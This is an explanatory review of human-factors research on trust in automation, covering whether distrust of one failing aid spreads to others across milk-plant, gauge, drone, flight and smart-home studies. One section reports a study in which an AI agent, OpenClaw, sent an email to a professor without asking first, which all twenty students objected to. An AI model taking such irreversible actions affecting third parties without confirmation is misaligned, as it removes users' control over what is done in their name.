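Holthausen tested the situational trust scale for automated driving in two studies. In the first, people watched videos of automated driving, and their scores after a near failure differed from those after uneventful drives. In the second, participants drove two routes in a simulator, one with only automated lane keeping and one with adaptive cruise control as well. Holthausen concluded from both studies that situational trust is distinct from general trust in automation. The studies are mainly evidence for temporal specificity, because the scale distinguishes situations more than parts of the car.

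Researchers can also ask about trust in a single function. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, surveyed drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under supervision. Trust in the car to maintain its speed and its distance from the car ahead averaged 4.41 out of 5. A designer can learn something about cruise control from that figure, but not how the same drivers would feel about an automatic lane change.

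Pak, Rovira and colleagues, in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, compared many technologies in one experiment. They gave 146 students, military cadets and older adults 16 short stories about consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. In half the stories the technology only supplied information, as a blood glucose meter does. In the other half it decided or acted, as an insulin pump does. The technology worked well in half the stories of each kind and badly in the rest. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether its character should trust the technology.

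A technology's domain affected trust at least as much as its reliability did. With other effects set aside, domain explained 36% of the remaining variation in trust, and reliability explained 30%. Students' average trust was 5.1 for consumer electronics and 5.0 for transport, but only 4.1 for banking and 4.0 for health. Older adults' averages ranged from 6.3 for transport to 3.8 for health.

Cadets trusted technology that supplied information more than technology that decided or acted, with average ratings of 5.8 and 3.5. In health the gap was wider, 6.2 against 2.7, so the overall health average of 4.4 was misleading about both kinds of device, as in the plant example. A researcher who compared only domains would have missed this gap and might have concluded that cadets had a single attitude to technology, because the differences between domains were not significant.

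The experiment has weaknesses. Each story featured a different technology, so a difference between domains may come partly from the technologies themselves, such as a faulty pacemaker in one story and a faulty spell checker in another. Participants didn't use any of these technologies, and saying that a character "should" trust something isn't quite the same as trusting it oneself.

### One agent, five tasks

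All of this favours asking about each source. But a single source can now do very different kinds of work, and *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that people may not trust it equally with all of them. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task they rated from 1 to 5, among other things, how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

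| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers used a Friedman test, which ranks the five tasks within each student's answers and then checks whether some tasks rank consistently higher than others. For trust it gave a chi-square of 16.08 (p = .003), so chance alone would rarely produce differences this consistent. Kendall's *W* expresses how far the students agreed on the ranking, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. With *N* students and *k* tasks,

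$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)} = \frac{16.08}{20 \times 4} = 0.20$$

which is modest agreement. A low *W* doesn't mean that each student trusted the agent equally with every task. If half the class had trusted it most with email and the other half least, their rankings would have cancelled out.

Pochampally and colleagues found that students' trust in the agent differed between sending an email and the other four tasks. Every significant difference between two tasks involved the email, and average trust in the other four varied by only 0.15 points. These data support two levels of trust across the five tasks, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that students calibrated their trust "per task rather than per agent". The study also did not show calibration in the usual sense, which would require comparing trust with how capable the agent actually was at each task.

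It is also unclear why the email stood out. It was the only task in which the agent did something that reached another person and could not be undone. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to. But they also rated the email the least successful task, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once, and suggest an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to outsiders separately.

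Even so, a single score for the agent would have hidden the exception. Average trust across the five tasks was 3.72, which is close to the figure for four of them but 0.62 points too high for the task in which a mistake would have reached a professor.

### Where to stop dividing

Trust in an agent can be too broad to measure as one thing, and so can trust in it for a single task. A student might trust the agent to email a friend but not a professor, or to get the facts right but not the tone. Similarly, *A new perspective on trust in marital relationships*, a dissertation from Texas Tech University, argues that even trust in a spouse is too broad, and introduces an 11-item scale for trust in specific areas of the relationship.

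Measuring trust in each source separately can quickly increase the number of questions. The chemical plant has three aids, and asking about trust in each aid's alarms and in its silence during start-up, steady running and shutdown gives 18 things to rate. With McGrath and colleagues' three-item short form, that would take 54 answers. Many would probably be guesses, since nobody has much experience of, say, the flow aid's silence during shutdown.

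It is sensible to make a trust measure as specific as the decision it informs. A plant manager choosing whether to install the panel can ask about the panel as a whole, while an engineer who can replace one aid needs a rating for each. An operator deciding whether to close a valve when the temperature alarm sounds during start-up needs a rating of that aid's alarms during start-up. Two functions that share an on-off switch can share a question, at least when the decision is whether to leave them on. This approach follows from Lee and See's point that trust depends on a goal, and it sometimes favours a global score.

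The rule requires a researcher to know in advance which decision matters. If she doesn't, it is safer to start with separate questions in a pilot study and merge those that people still answer alike after a failure.

Users of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide what an agent may do without permission. Pochampally and colleagues propose settings by type of action, such as having the agent always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. They also warn that people given too many settings may stop engaging with them and allow the agent too much or too little.

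## Whether one failing aid lowers trust in the others

Separate ratings of several aids are worth collecting only if they sometimes differ, and they are most likely to differ after one aid fails. If the temperature aid fails repeatedly, the plant operator may also lose trust in the pressure and flow aids (system-wide trust), or her trust in them may stay the same (component-specific trust). Spillover is any change in trust in one source caused by the behaviour of another.

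Two groups of researchers have studied whether distrust spreads from one aid or component to others, and they have mostly reached opposite conclusions. Moray and his co-workers had people run simulated milk plants and found that distrust stayed with the faulty component. Rice and his colleagues gave people several gauges, each with its own aid, and found that distrust of one aid spread to the rest.

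### Distrust in a milk plant

Muir and Moray ran the earliest of these experiments in the 1980s, although their journal article, *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), came out after Lee and Moray's articles. Their operators supervised a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a three-way valve then sent milk between 70 and 85 °C to the output vat, hotter milk to waste, and cooler milk back to the start. Operators could set the pump's rate themselves or leave it to the automatic controller.

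The pump could have a control fault, which made it run at a different rate from the one requested, or a display fault, which made its screen show the wrong rate. Either error could be constant or vary at random. After using a pump, operators rated how much they trusted it overall, how much they trusted it to respond accurately, and how much they trusted its display.

Operators' distrust in one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent automatic component of the same plant or to other plants. Their distrust stayed local even though any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, including a fault that did not affect the plant's output.

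John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments on a similar plant with three automatic controllers. Lee and See later summarised this work as showing that a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, based on the dissertation, added a multitrait-multimethod analysis, which checks whether different measures of one thing agree with each other more than with measures of something else. By that test, trust was specific to each controller and distinct from the operator's confidence in running the plant by hand.

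Operators' general attitudes to automation still mattered to how much they used it. Lee found that operators' trust, self-confidence and personal bias towards automatic or manual control explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three controllers. In his third experiment, these biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. An operator could therefore trust each controller on its own record and still use all three less than a colleague would.

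The main weakness of the plant studies is their small size. According to a later replication, Muir and Moray's sample was six male engineering students, and a study of six people can easily miss a modest drop in trust. Their ratings did show distrust spreading between two functions of the pump, so a large spread to other components would probably have shown up too.

### The failed replications

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's study, with the outcome "failed". The entry doesn't specify which of the original findings failed to replicate, and a reader could easily assume that it was the finding about independent components.

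Muir and Moray also studied how the basis of operators' trust changes with experience. At first the best predictor of overall trust was faith that the pump would cope with future situations, then its dependability, and finally its predictability. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and tested this order twice at the University of Tsukuba. In the first replication, with 12 male students, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. In the second, with 12 engineering undergraduates, it was the best predictor at every stage except the end of training, when faith was.

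Jieun Lee asked participants only about the pump, because the original study had found no significant effect on trust in the three-way valve. The replications therefore could not show whether distrust of the pump spreads to an independent component, and they neither confirm nor contradict the original finding about the valve.

These experiments do bear on whether distrust spreads from one function of a component to another. In the original study, both control faults and display faults lowered overall trust in the pump, but in the replications only display faults did. The first replication, which analysed nine people after excluding three who crashed their plants, found no significant effects on the separate ratings of control and display. The second, which analysed ten people, did find significant effects. When the display error varied at random, trust in the display averaged 59.6 out of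 100, compared with 74.8 when the display was accurate. Trust in the pump's control also fell, from 80.8 to 69.0, although the display fault did not change how the pump ran.

Distrust of the display understandably spreads to the pump, because the operator learns how fast the pump is running by reading the display. If the reading wavers, she can't be sure whether the pump's speed is wavering too.

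There was less evidence that distrust spread in the other direction, from the pump to the display. Trust in the display was lower when the pump ran at a constantly wrong rate (64.5) than when it ran correctly (71.1). The difference was significant on the conventional test, but the Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about three to one.

### From two gauges to eight

The gauge experiments were designed to test directly whether people trust each component separately or the system as a whole. In Keller and Rice's experiment, 36 participants formed one overall impression of two aids, even though the aids differed in reliability. The participants also had a tracking task that simulated flying a drone.

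Keller and Rice's journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Participants could agree with an aid or ignore it, and one unreliable aid made them treat a reliable one worse.

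A single bad aid makes up half of a two-gauge system, so Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, only one of which had an imperfect aid. They also removed the tracking task and made the imperfect aid miss faults rather than raise false alarms. The loss of trust still spread to the other aids. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), Geels, Rice and colleagues also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. They measured how often people agreed with each aid and described people's strategy as "largely" system-wide, even when people had information and feedback about the aids.

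In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. The first aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid raised false alarms for some participants and missed faults for others. Both kinds of error changed how people treated the seven perfect aids, and false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. A 2013 journal article by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark reported the same pattern and also included a condition in which all eight aids were perfect.

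The difference between false alarms and misses is hard to explain if people track only one overall reliability value, because the bad aid was right 70% of the time in either case. False alarms also reduced people's reliance on the perfect aids' silence, in line with what Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found for a single aid.

"System-wide trust" also has two meanings. Keller and Rice describe something like an average across the aids. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, a later survey of passengers by Winter, Rice and Reid, describes operators who treat the entire system as unreliable once one device is. The table shows how reliable each aid would seem under each meaning if one aid were 70% reliable and the rest were perfect.

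| Number of aids | If people average the aids | If people judge all by the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 70% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 8 | 96.25% | 70% |

An operator who averages eight aids would distrust the good ones only slightly but trust the bad one about 26 points too much, so she needs a warning about that aid. An operator who judges all eight by the worst would be right about the bad aid but trust each of the others 30 points too little, so she needs reassurance about those seven. The researchers found that distrust spread even when the other seven aids were perfect, so people may give a bad aid more weight than a plain average would. However, a small drop in agreement with the seven aids would also fit an average.

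### A ratio for partial spillover

"System-wide" and "component-specific" are labels for two extremes, and a measured result can fall anywhere between them. A simple ratio shows where:

$$R = \frac{\text{change in trust in the working source}}{\text{change in trust in the failed source}}$$

This spillover ratio can be calculated using only the averages that such studies collect, but it is not an established measure, and the researchers did not report it. The numbers in the table are invented. In each row, trust in both aids starts at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

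| Pattern | Failed aid | Working aid | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-specific | 5 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 0 |
| Partial spillover | 5 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 0.25 |
| Fully system-wide | 5 → 1 | 5 → 1 | 1 |
| Contrast | 5 → 1 | 5 → 6 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the working aid gains trust because it looks good beside the failed one.

Both changes should be compared with those in people who saw no failure, since trust can change with practice alone. The ratio also means little if trust in the failed source hardly changed, because its denominator is then close to zero. An average can also hide differences between operators. If half have a ratio of 0 and half have a ratio of 1, the group average is near 0.5 although nobody shows partial spillover.

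In Jieun Lee's second replication, trust in the pump's faulty display fell by 15.1 points and trust in its control fell by 11.8, a ratio of 0.78.

### An imagined flight and an imagined car

Rice and colleagues studied passengers and drivers rather than operators. In their first study, 94 Americans recruited online imagined a four-hour commercial flight. In one version, an alarm sounds and oxygen masks fall from the ceiling, and the pilot then explains that the automation behind the masks has failed and there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. All participants rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screen at the seat, on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

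The second study had the same design, but 120 Americans imagined driving a rental car. In one version, the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. Participants rated the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

The table gives partial eta squared for each effect, which is the share of variation it explains once the other effects are set aside.

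| Effect | Flight | Rental car |
|---|---|---|
| Failure or no failure | .37 | .33 |
| Which device people rated | .30 | .31 |
| Interaction of the two | .29 | .30 |

Rice and colleagues read these results as a replication of system-wide trust, but the interaction complicates that reading because it means the failure lowered trust in some devices more than in others. A fully system-wide loss would have lowered trust in all five equally, with no interaction.

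The overall effect of failure is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks, because it averages over all five devices, including the failed one. If trust in the masks fell by 4 points and trust in the other four devices did not change, the average would still fall by 0.8 points, and the analysis could show both a large effect of failure and a large interaction. A test has to leave out the failed device to establish spillover.

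The published statistics do allow a rough estimate of the ratio. Assume that the two groups were of equal size, that the four working devices lost equal amounts of trust, and that ratings varied equally for all devices. Let ρ be the correlation between one person's ratings of any two devices within a group. Then

$$R = \frac{2-k}{2+4k}, \qquad k = 2\sqrt{\frac{F_{\text{interaction}}}{F_{\text{failure}}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+4\rho}}$$

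where each *F* is the test statistic for that effect, a comparison of the effect with random variation. For the flight, the values were 38.16 for the interaction and 53.10 for failure. For the car they were 51.24 and 56.95. If ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.6, *R* comes to between 0.18 and 0.33 for the flight and between 0.15 and 0.29 for the car. So for each point of trust that people lost in the oxygen masks, they probably lost something like a quarter of a point in the autopilot. If ρ were zero there would be almost no spillover at all, but people who rate one device highly usually do the same for the next.

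Rice and colleagues also tested whether about a dozen traits, including age, gender and income, predict who loses trust. Only negative feelings when automated devices fail did. These feelings explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the working devices on the flight and 18% in the car.

In the earlier survey by Winter and colleagues, 98 Europeans responded to the same story about the flight, with quite different results. In most cases, trust in the working devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, so the ratio was close to 1. The effect of failure was much smaller (.09), and the interaction was tiny (.02) and just short of significance.

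Those Europeans also gave almost the same average rating to every device, from the landing gear to the video screen (partial eta squared .001). They may have seen the aircraft as one thing, but the same pattern would appear if many of them repeated one number down the page. That would produce a ratio near 1 whatever they thought of the autopilot.

### Why the answers differ

Most of these results fall between a single overall attitude and separate trust in each source. The ratio is roughly a quarter in the American surveys and about three quarters for the two functions of the pump, and Geels and colleagues call their gauge results only "largely" system-wide. Neither view alone predicts this. If people held a single attitude, they would have no reason to doubt the masks more than the flaps, and if they judged each source only on its own record, oxygen masks that deployed falsely would not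 affect their trust in the flaps.

The milk plant studies are the clearest case of distrust spreading almost not at all, but they differ from the other studies in several ways. Muir and Moray's operators had at least seven training sessions before the experiment in which to learn what each component did, whereas the passengers read only a paragraph. John Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials, so a single rating taken right after a failure may record general distrust that would later have narrowed to the faulty component. It could equally record distrust that had not finished spreading.

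The participants in Keller and Rice's experiment were also busy. Someone steering a drone may not have enough attention left to keep a separate record of each aid. Heavy workload can't be the whole explanation, though, because Rice and Geels removed the second task and still found a system-wide pattern. Gauges that look alike and do the same job may be harder to judge separately than a pump and a valve.

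The measures differ as well. Moray's group asked operators how much they trusted each component, while Rice's group inferred trust in the gauge experiments from how often people went along with the aids. A participant might know which of eight aids is unreliable but still find it easier to check every gauge the same way, in which case her dependence would be system-wide even though her trust was component-specific. The surveys did ask about trust, but they described hypothetical failures of machines nobody had used. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that what people say about such a situation may differ from what they would do in it.

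The studies that use different methods also come from different research groups. Moray co-wrote the original plant papers and chaired the committee for John Lee's dissertation, and Rice co-wrote all the gauge experiments and both surveys. Some of the disagreement may come from how each group designs its tasks rather than from anything about trust in aircraft or dairies.

### When it makes sense to doubt a working aid

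Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" for passengers to assume that a failed component is related to the others. Whether it is illogical depends on what the passengers know. The same airline maintains the masks, the flaps and the landing gear, and the same rental company maintains the fuel light and the brakes, so a fault in a part people can see is some evidence about the upkeep of parts they can't.

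A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose the plant operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the maintenance contractor has neglected her panel. A neglected aid has a 50% chance of failing in any month, and a well-kept one has a 2% chance. Before anything goes wrong, she should put the chance that the pressure aid fails next month at about 7%. Then the temperature aid fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance of neglect becomes

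$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.74$$

and the chance that the pressure aid fails next month rises to about 37%. She has seen nothing wrong with the pressure aid, and she is still right to trust it much less. If she knew that the temperature aid had failed because of a crack in its own sensor, the figure should have stayed at 7%.

A shared manufacturer can link components, just as shared maintenance can. Winter and colleagues ask whether news of the Boeing 787's battery faults made people trust the aircraft's other functions, or Boeing itself, less. Doubts about the other functions would be reasonable if the batteries failed because of poor quality control across the whole aircraft, but not if the cause was specific to the batteries.

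Rice and colleagues stress that distrust spread even though participants had no information about the other devices' reliability. But that lack of information makes the spread easier to justify, since participants had only indirect evidence to go on. The spread is harder to justify in the gauge experiments, where the perfect aids kept giving correct advice and each correct answer should have weakened any suspicion of a common cause. In the invented plant, five months without a fault in the pressure aid would bring the operator's estimate back down to about 6%.

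The right amount of spillover therefore depends on the pair of components, and a designer who tried to eliminate it entirely would sometimes be keeping people from making a sound inference. The practical advice from Rice and colleagues fits this better than the word "illogical" does. They want pilots to learn which systems depend on one another and which are independent, and they suggest displays that show the independence.

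When one aid's failure wrongly lowers trust in another, whether that trust recovers depends partly on the kind of automation. Lee and See point out that people can watch an aid that only supplies information even when they aren't relying on it, but they can't observe an automatic controller at work unless they leave it switched on. If the operator's pressure aid only sounds alarms, she can check each one and find that her doubts were unfounded. But if it also controls a valve and she switches it off after the temperature aid fails, she won't see the five months of good performance that should have restored her trust.

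## What leads people to separate or merge their sources

An operator can distrust one aid and still trust the others only if she can tell which one is failing. In some experiments people had little chance to find out, so they may have trusted all the aids equally only because they lacked this information.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested whether information about each source's performance helps. Participants supervised four simulated drones, which flew to targets and labelled them as enemy or friendly. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, with 161 students. Some students had four drones that were always right, while others had three that were always right and one that was right only 70% of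 the time. Before accepting a label, students could look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds. Some students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response, while the rest got neither.

Without this information, students with an inaccurate drone trusted all four drones about equally. Informed students' ratings were closer to each drone's actual accuracy. But Walliser and colleagues found that when one drone was inaccurate, even informed students made more errors, checked more photographs, and gave the three perfect drones lower trust ratings.

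The equal ratings from uninformed students are weak evidence of a single attitude, because those students could identify the unreliable drone only by spotting mistakes in photographs they saw briefly and remembering which drone had made them. The informed students are a better test, because they knew that the other three drones were perfect and still trusted them less. Some may have doubted the accuracy figures, or found it simpler to check everything.

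The information also helped trust ratings more than performance, so a designer who judged this remedy by a questionnaire alone would overestimate its value. The experiment can't show whether the accuracy figures or the feedback made the difference, because students received both together. Walliser and colleagues recommended carefully designed cues and training, and returned to remedies in *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (2023).

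### Where people draw the boundaries of a system

Kluck and colleagues (2018) tried making the sources look different. According to Lopez et al., half the participants worked with four drones that looked alike, and the other half with four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance pointed to system-wide trust in both groups. Lopez et al. suspect that people noticed the differences but still saw each drone as "just another UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle).

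*Perceptual discrimination in the face perception of robots is attenuated*, a 2023 paper, argues that this kind of merging happens because people have too little experience with robots, or too little motivation to look closely, to notice what is distinctive about each one. On this account, good experiences with one robot can also raise trust in others, so that people rely too much on robots that have not proved reliable.

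But recognising a source as an individual is no reason to think it fails independently. Drones of different colours, for instance, may all use the same recognition software. Shaw raises the related possibility that component-specific trust is more accurate only when the components function differently.

Where people draw the boundaries of a system may matter more. Lopez et al. argue that this depends more on how the system appears to its users than on how complicated its software is. Adaptive cruise control may run many algorithms, but a driver can think of it as one function. People learn these boundaries from the interface and from using the system.

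An interface can also lead people to divide a system wrongly. If the chemical plant's three aids have separate screens but depend on one computer, the operator may think they are independent, even though a single fault could disable all three. Lopez et al. point out that a designer may want people to merge components, for instance in a plant that is safe only while every subsystem works. An operator there would be right to stop using everything after one failure.

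One survey gives some evidence that similarity matters. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, asked 400 people in the United States and India to imagine a flight. In one version, the aircraft descends unexpectedly and the pilot admits he made a mistake. Participants then rated their trust in five people, including the pilot and co-pilot, and in five automated devices.

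The pilot's error lowered trust in both the other people and the devices, but it was linked somewhat more strongly to trust in the people. Among Americans, the correlation between reading about the error and trust was −0.55 for the other four people and −0.48 for the devices. Among Indians, the figures were −0.36 and −0.26. This would fit the idea that distrust spreads further between similar sources. However, a co-pilot both resembles the pilot and works with him, so the survey can't separate the effects of similarity and functional relatedness. To separate them, researchers would need to compare similar-looking sources that work independently with different-looking sources that share a part.

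### One voice or four

Lopez et al. tried a stronger cue than appearance by giving each component its own name and voice. In a simulated phone app, 82 students set the brightness of the lights in four rooms. They could move a slider themselves or leave it to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different one for each room.

The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, it set the living-room lights correctly only 60% of the time but never failed in the other rooms. Whenever students delegated a room to the automation, they heard whether it had succeeded. After each block of trials, they rated their trust in the automation in each room from 0 to 100.

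| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failing) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| Average | 46.2 | 54.1 | 44.9 | 37.4 |

With four voices, trust in the working rooms fell by about 3 points, which was not a significant change, and the spillover ratio was about 0.15. With one voice, trust in the working rooms rose by about 19 points, and the ratio was about −0.74.

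Lopez et al. conclude that one voice led to system-wide trust and four voices to component-specific trust. They count any influence of one component on trust in another as system-wide, whatever its direction. This use of the term is consistent, but it covers two opposite results. In the gauge experiments, a bad aid lowered trust in good ones, whereas in this study trust in the rooms that worked rose as trust in the living room fell.

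The ratings also make it unlikely that students with one voice saw the house as a single system. After the failures, they rated the working rooms 44 points above the living room, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. Their trust in the working rooms was also closer to what those rooms deserved, since they had never failed. If the purpose of separate voices is better calibration, these results count against using them.

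Lopez et al. consider another explanation, that students with one voice were late in calibrating their trust. Average trust was only about 45 after a block without errors, so it had room to rise. Students had also seen little of the automation by then, because they had delegated each room in only about 35% of the trials and had heard about four successes per room on average. In the second block, students with one voice delegated each working room about half the time and heard about 24 more successes.

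Lopez et al. still prefer the system-wide reading, because trust in the working rooms changed while their reliability stayed the same and the living room's fell. But the extra practice and the living-room failures came in the same block, so late calibration would have produced the same pattern. The students with four voices provide better evidence against late calibration. They heard about 17 more successes for each working room, and their trust in those rooms didn't rise. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the groups. A third group whose four rooms all kept working would have shown how much trust rises without any failure.

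One possible explanation is that a single assistant makes the fault easier to locate. If the same voice succeeds in three rooms but keeps failing in the living room, the problem seems to lie in the room rather than in the assistant. People can't make that comparison with four separate assistants. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking students what they thought had gone wrong.

Students' use of the automation followed a similar pattern. With one voice, the share of trials in which they delegated the working rooms rose from 34% to 51%, while with four voices it stayed about the same, at 36% and then 35%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Lopez et al. conclude that the number of voices did not affect use. With 41 students per group and wide variation between students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

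A global score would have shown almost none of this, because average trust across both groups and all four rooms was 45.5 before the living room began to fail and 45.8 afterwards.

### Assimilation and contrast

Spillover is called assimilation when it moves trust in a second source closer to trust in the first, and contrast when it moves it further away. The change among students with one voice was contrast, if it was spillover. The drone experiments mostly found assimilation.

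The identity of the sources may influence whether people separate or merge them. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had 330 participants search two video feeds for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs, with an aid advising on each feed. Ross set the poor aids at 75% accuracy so that they would be worse than people working without an aid, who had been right about 82% of the time in an earlier experiment. The good aids were 95% accurate.

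Ross presented the two aids as two people, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. When one aid was good and the other poor, each affected how people judged and relied on the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on what people believed the aids were. Lopez et al. cite this work as a precedent for their own contrast, because a reliable aid can seem more trustworthy beside an unreliable one.

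People in the same situation may also differ. Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang's 2026 study of teams with several artificial agents is summarised in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026). When participants judged one agent in the presence of another, some showed assimilation, some contrast and some no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

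If people differ in this way, a group average can be badly misleading. In the invented example below, ten operators each lose 4 points of trust in an aid that failed, but their trust in a working aid changes differently.

| Pattern | Operators | Change in failed aid | Change in working aid | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 4 | −4 | −1 | 0.25 |
| No bias | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
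| Contrast | 2 | −4 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Whole group | 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The average suggests component-specific trust, although six of the ten operators let one aid affect their trust in the other. Four show assimilation and need reassurance about the working aid. Two show contrast, with larger changes in their ratings, and may now trust that aid too much. A designer who relied on the average would miss both problems.

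Something similar could explain the small changes that Lopez et al. found with four voices. In that group, the standard deviation of trust in the working rooms, which measures how widely students differed, rose from about 36 points to about 41. In the group with one voice, it stayed at about 35 or 36. The spread would probably widen if some students gained trust while others lost it, but it could also have widened for other reasons.

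The opposite danger is that measurement error makes people who are really alike appear to show different patterns. If every operator had the same slight tendency towards assimilation, careless ratings would still make a few seem to show contrast. Researchers would need to test each person with several pairs of agents to find out whether the person's pattern is consistent across them.

### Who merges and who separates

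Some personal traits raise or lower trust in every source without predicting who will tell the sources apart. Complacency was one such trait in Ross's study, which measured it with the scale by Singh and colleagues. Among participants who worked with a good and a poor robot of different types, those with higher complacency scores placed more trust in both the poor robot (correlation 0.47) and the good one (0.49).

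In the same group, by contrast, people with a stronger tendency to see human qualities in non-human things trusted the poor robot much less (a correlation of −0.62) but trusted the good one about as much as others did (−0.09). They seem to have separated the robots more sharply, which would fit the idea that people distinguish sources better when they see them as individuals. But Ross did not find this pattern for people or for robots of the same type. She also examined a great many correlations, some of which would look strong by chance, so this finding needs to be replicated.

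Feelings may also lead people to merge their sources. Rice and colleagues had found that negative feelings about failing automation predicted lost trust in working devices. Mehta and colleagues asked participants who imagined being passengers how they felt about the flight. Among Americans, the link between the pilot's error and trust in the devices shrank from −0.48 to −0.03 after allowing for those feelings.

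Mehta and colleagues conclude that emotion rather than logic drove the responses. Their analysis can't establish this, because a passenger who reasons that a careless pilot may work for a careless airline will also feel worse about the flight. Both explanations predict the same correlations. A study could separate them by giving passengers good evidence that the devices are independent of the pilot. Distrust based on reasoning should then shrink, even if the passengers still feel uneasy.

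Trust in the people and devices that had not failed also fell less among Indian participants than among Americans, though the difference was small (partial eta squared .02). Mehta and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences, such as a greater tolerance of uncertainty in India, but they did not measure these attitudes in their participants.

Researchers have made more progress in predicting how trust in a single aid changes. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people do a surveillance task with an automated threat detector and sorted them into three types by how their trust developed. A similar study with several aids could show whether the characteristics that predict these types also predict assimilation or contrast.

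### Freedom, workload and experience

Lopez et al. suggest that people separate sources more readily when they are free to decide how to use the automation. Many experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. Under such pressure, people may feel they must depend on the automation for everything. In the simulated house, students could work at their own pace and faced no penalty for mistakes. They rated their confidence in managing without the automation above 90 out of 100.

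The milk plant experiments fit this account, since operators could run the pump by hand and their distrust stayed confined to it. But both groups in the smart-home experiment could also take control, and only one showed component-specific trust. Being able to take control may let people separate their sources without being enough to make them do it. The American surveys by Rice and colleagues don't support the account either. The estimated spillover was much the same for the flight and the car, even though a driver can switch off cruise control and a passenger can't take over from an aircraft's wing flaps. But those failures were imaginary, and people may not have thought about what they could control.

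Workload is a different explanation from the freedom to choose manual control, although experiments often mix the two. A time limit, for example, makes people busier and leaves them less choice about what to do by hand. In Rice and Geels's gauge experiment, people merged their sources without a heavy workload, but a heavy workload could still make merging more likely. An experiment could test this by letting everyone choose manual control and giving only half of them a second task.

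There is some evidence that people are more likely to separate their sources after longer experience with a system. Lopez et al. know of only three studies of trust in several components that ran over multiple days, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). All three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most other experiments, including the one with the smart home, gave people about an hour or less with the system.

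This pattern is suggestive, but Lee and Moray's operators had both long practice and the freedom to take manual control, and either could explain their results. If the students with four voices really did separate the rooms, long practice can't be essential. Training may also matter. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research on whether distrust of some drones lowers trust in others. The researchers wanted future studies to test whether operator training or a mix of different drones reduces the effect. One of them, Joseph Lyons, warned that their sample was small.

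A study could directly test whether experience helps people separate their sources by following operators for several weeks and making one aid fail at different times for different people. If experience does help, a failure in the first week should reduce trust in the other aids more than the same failure in the sixth week.

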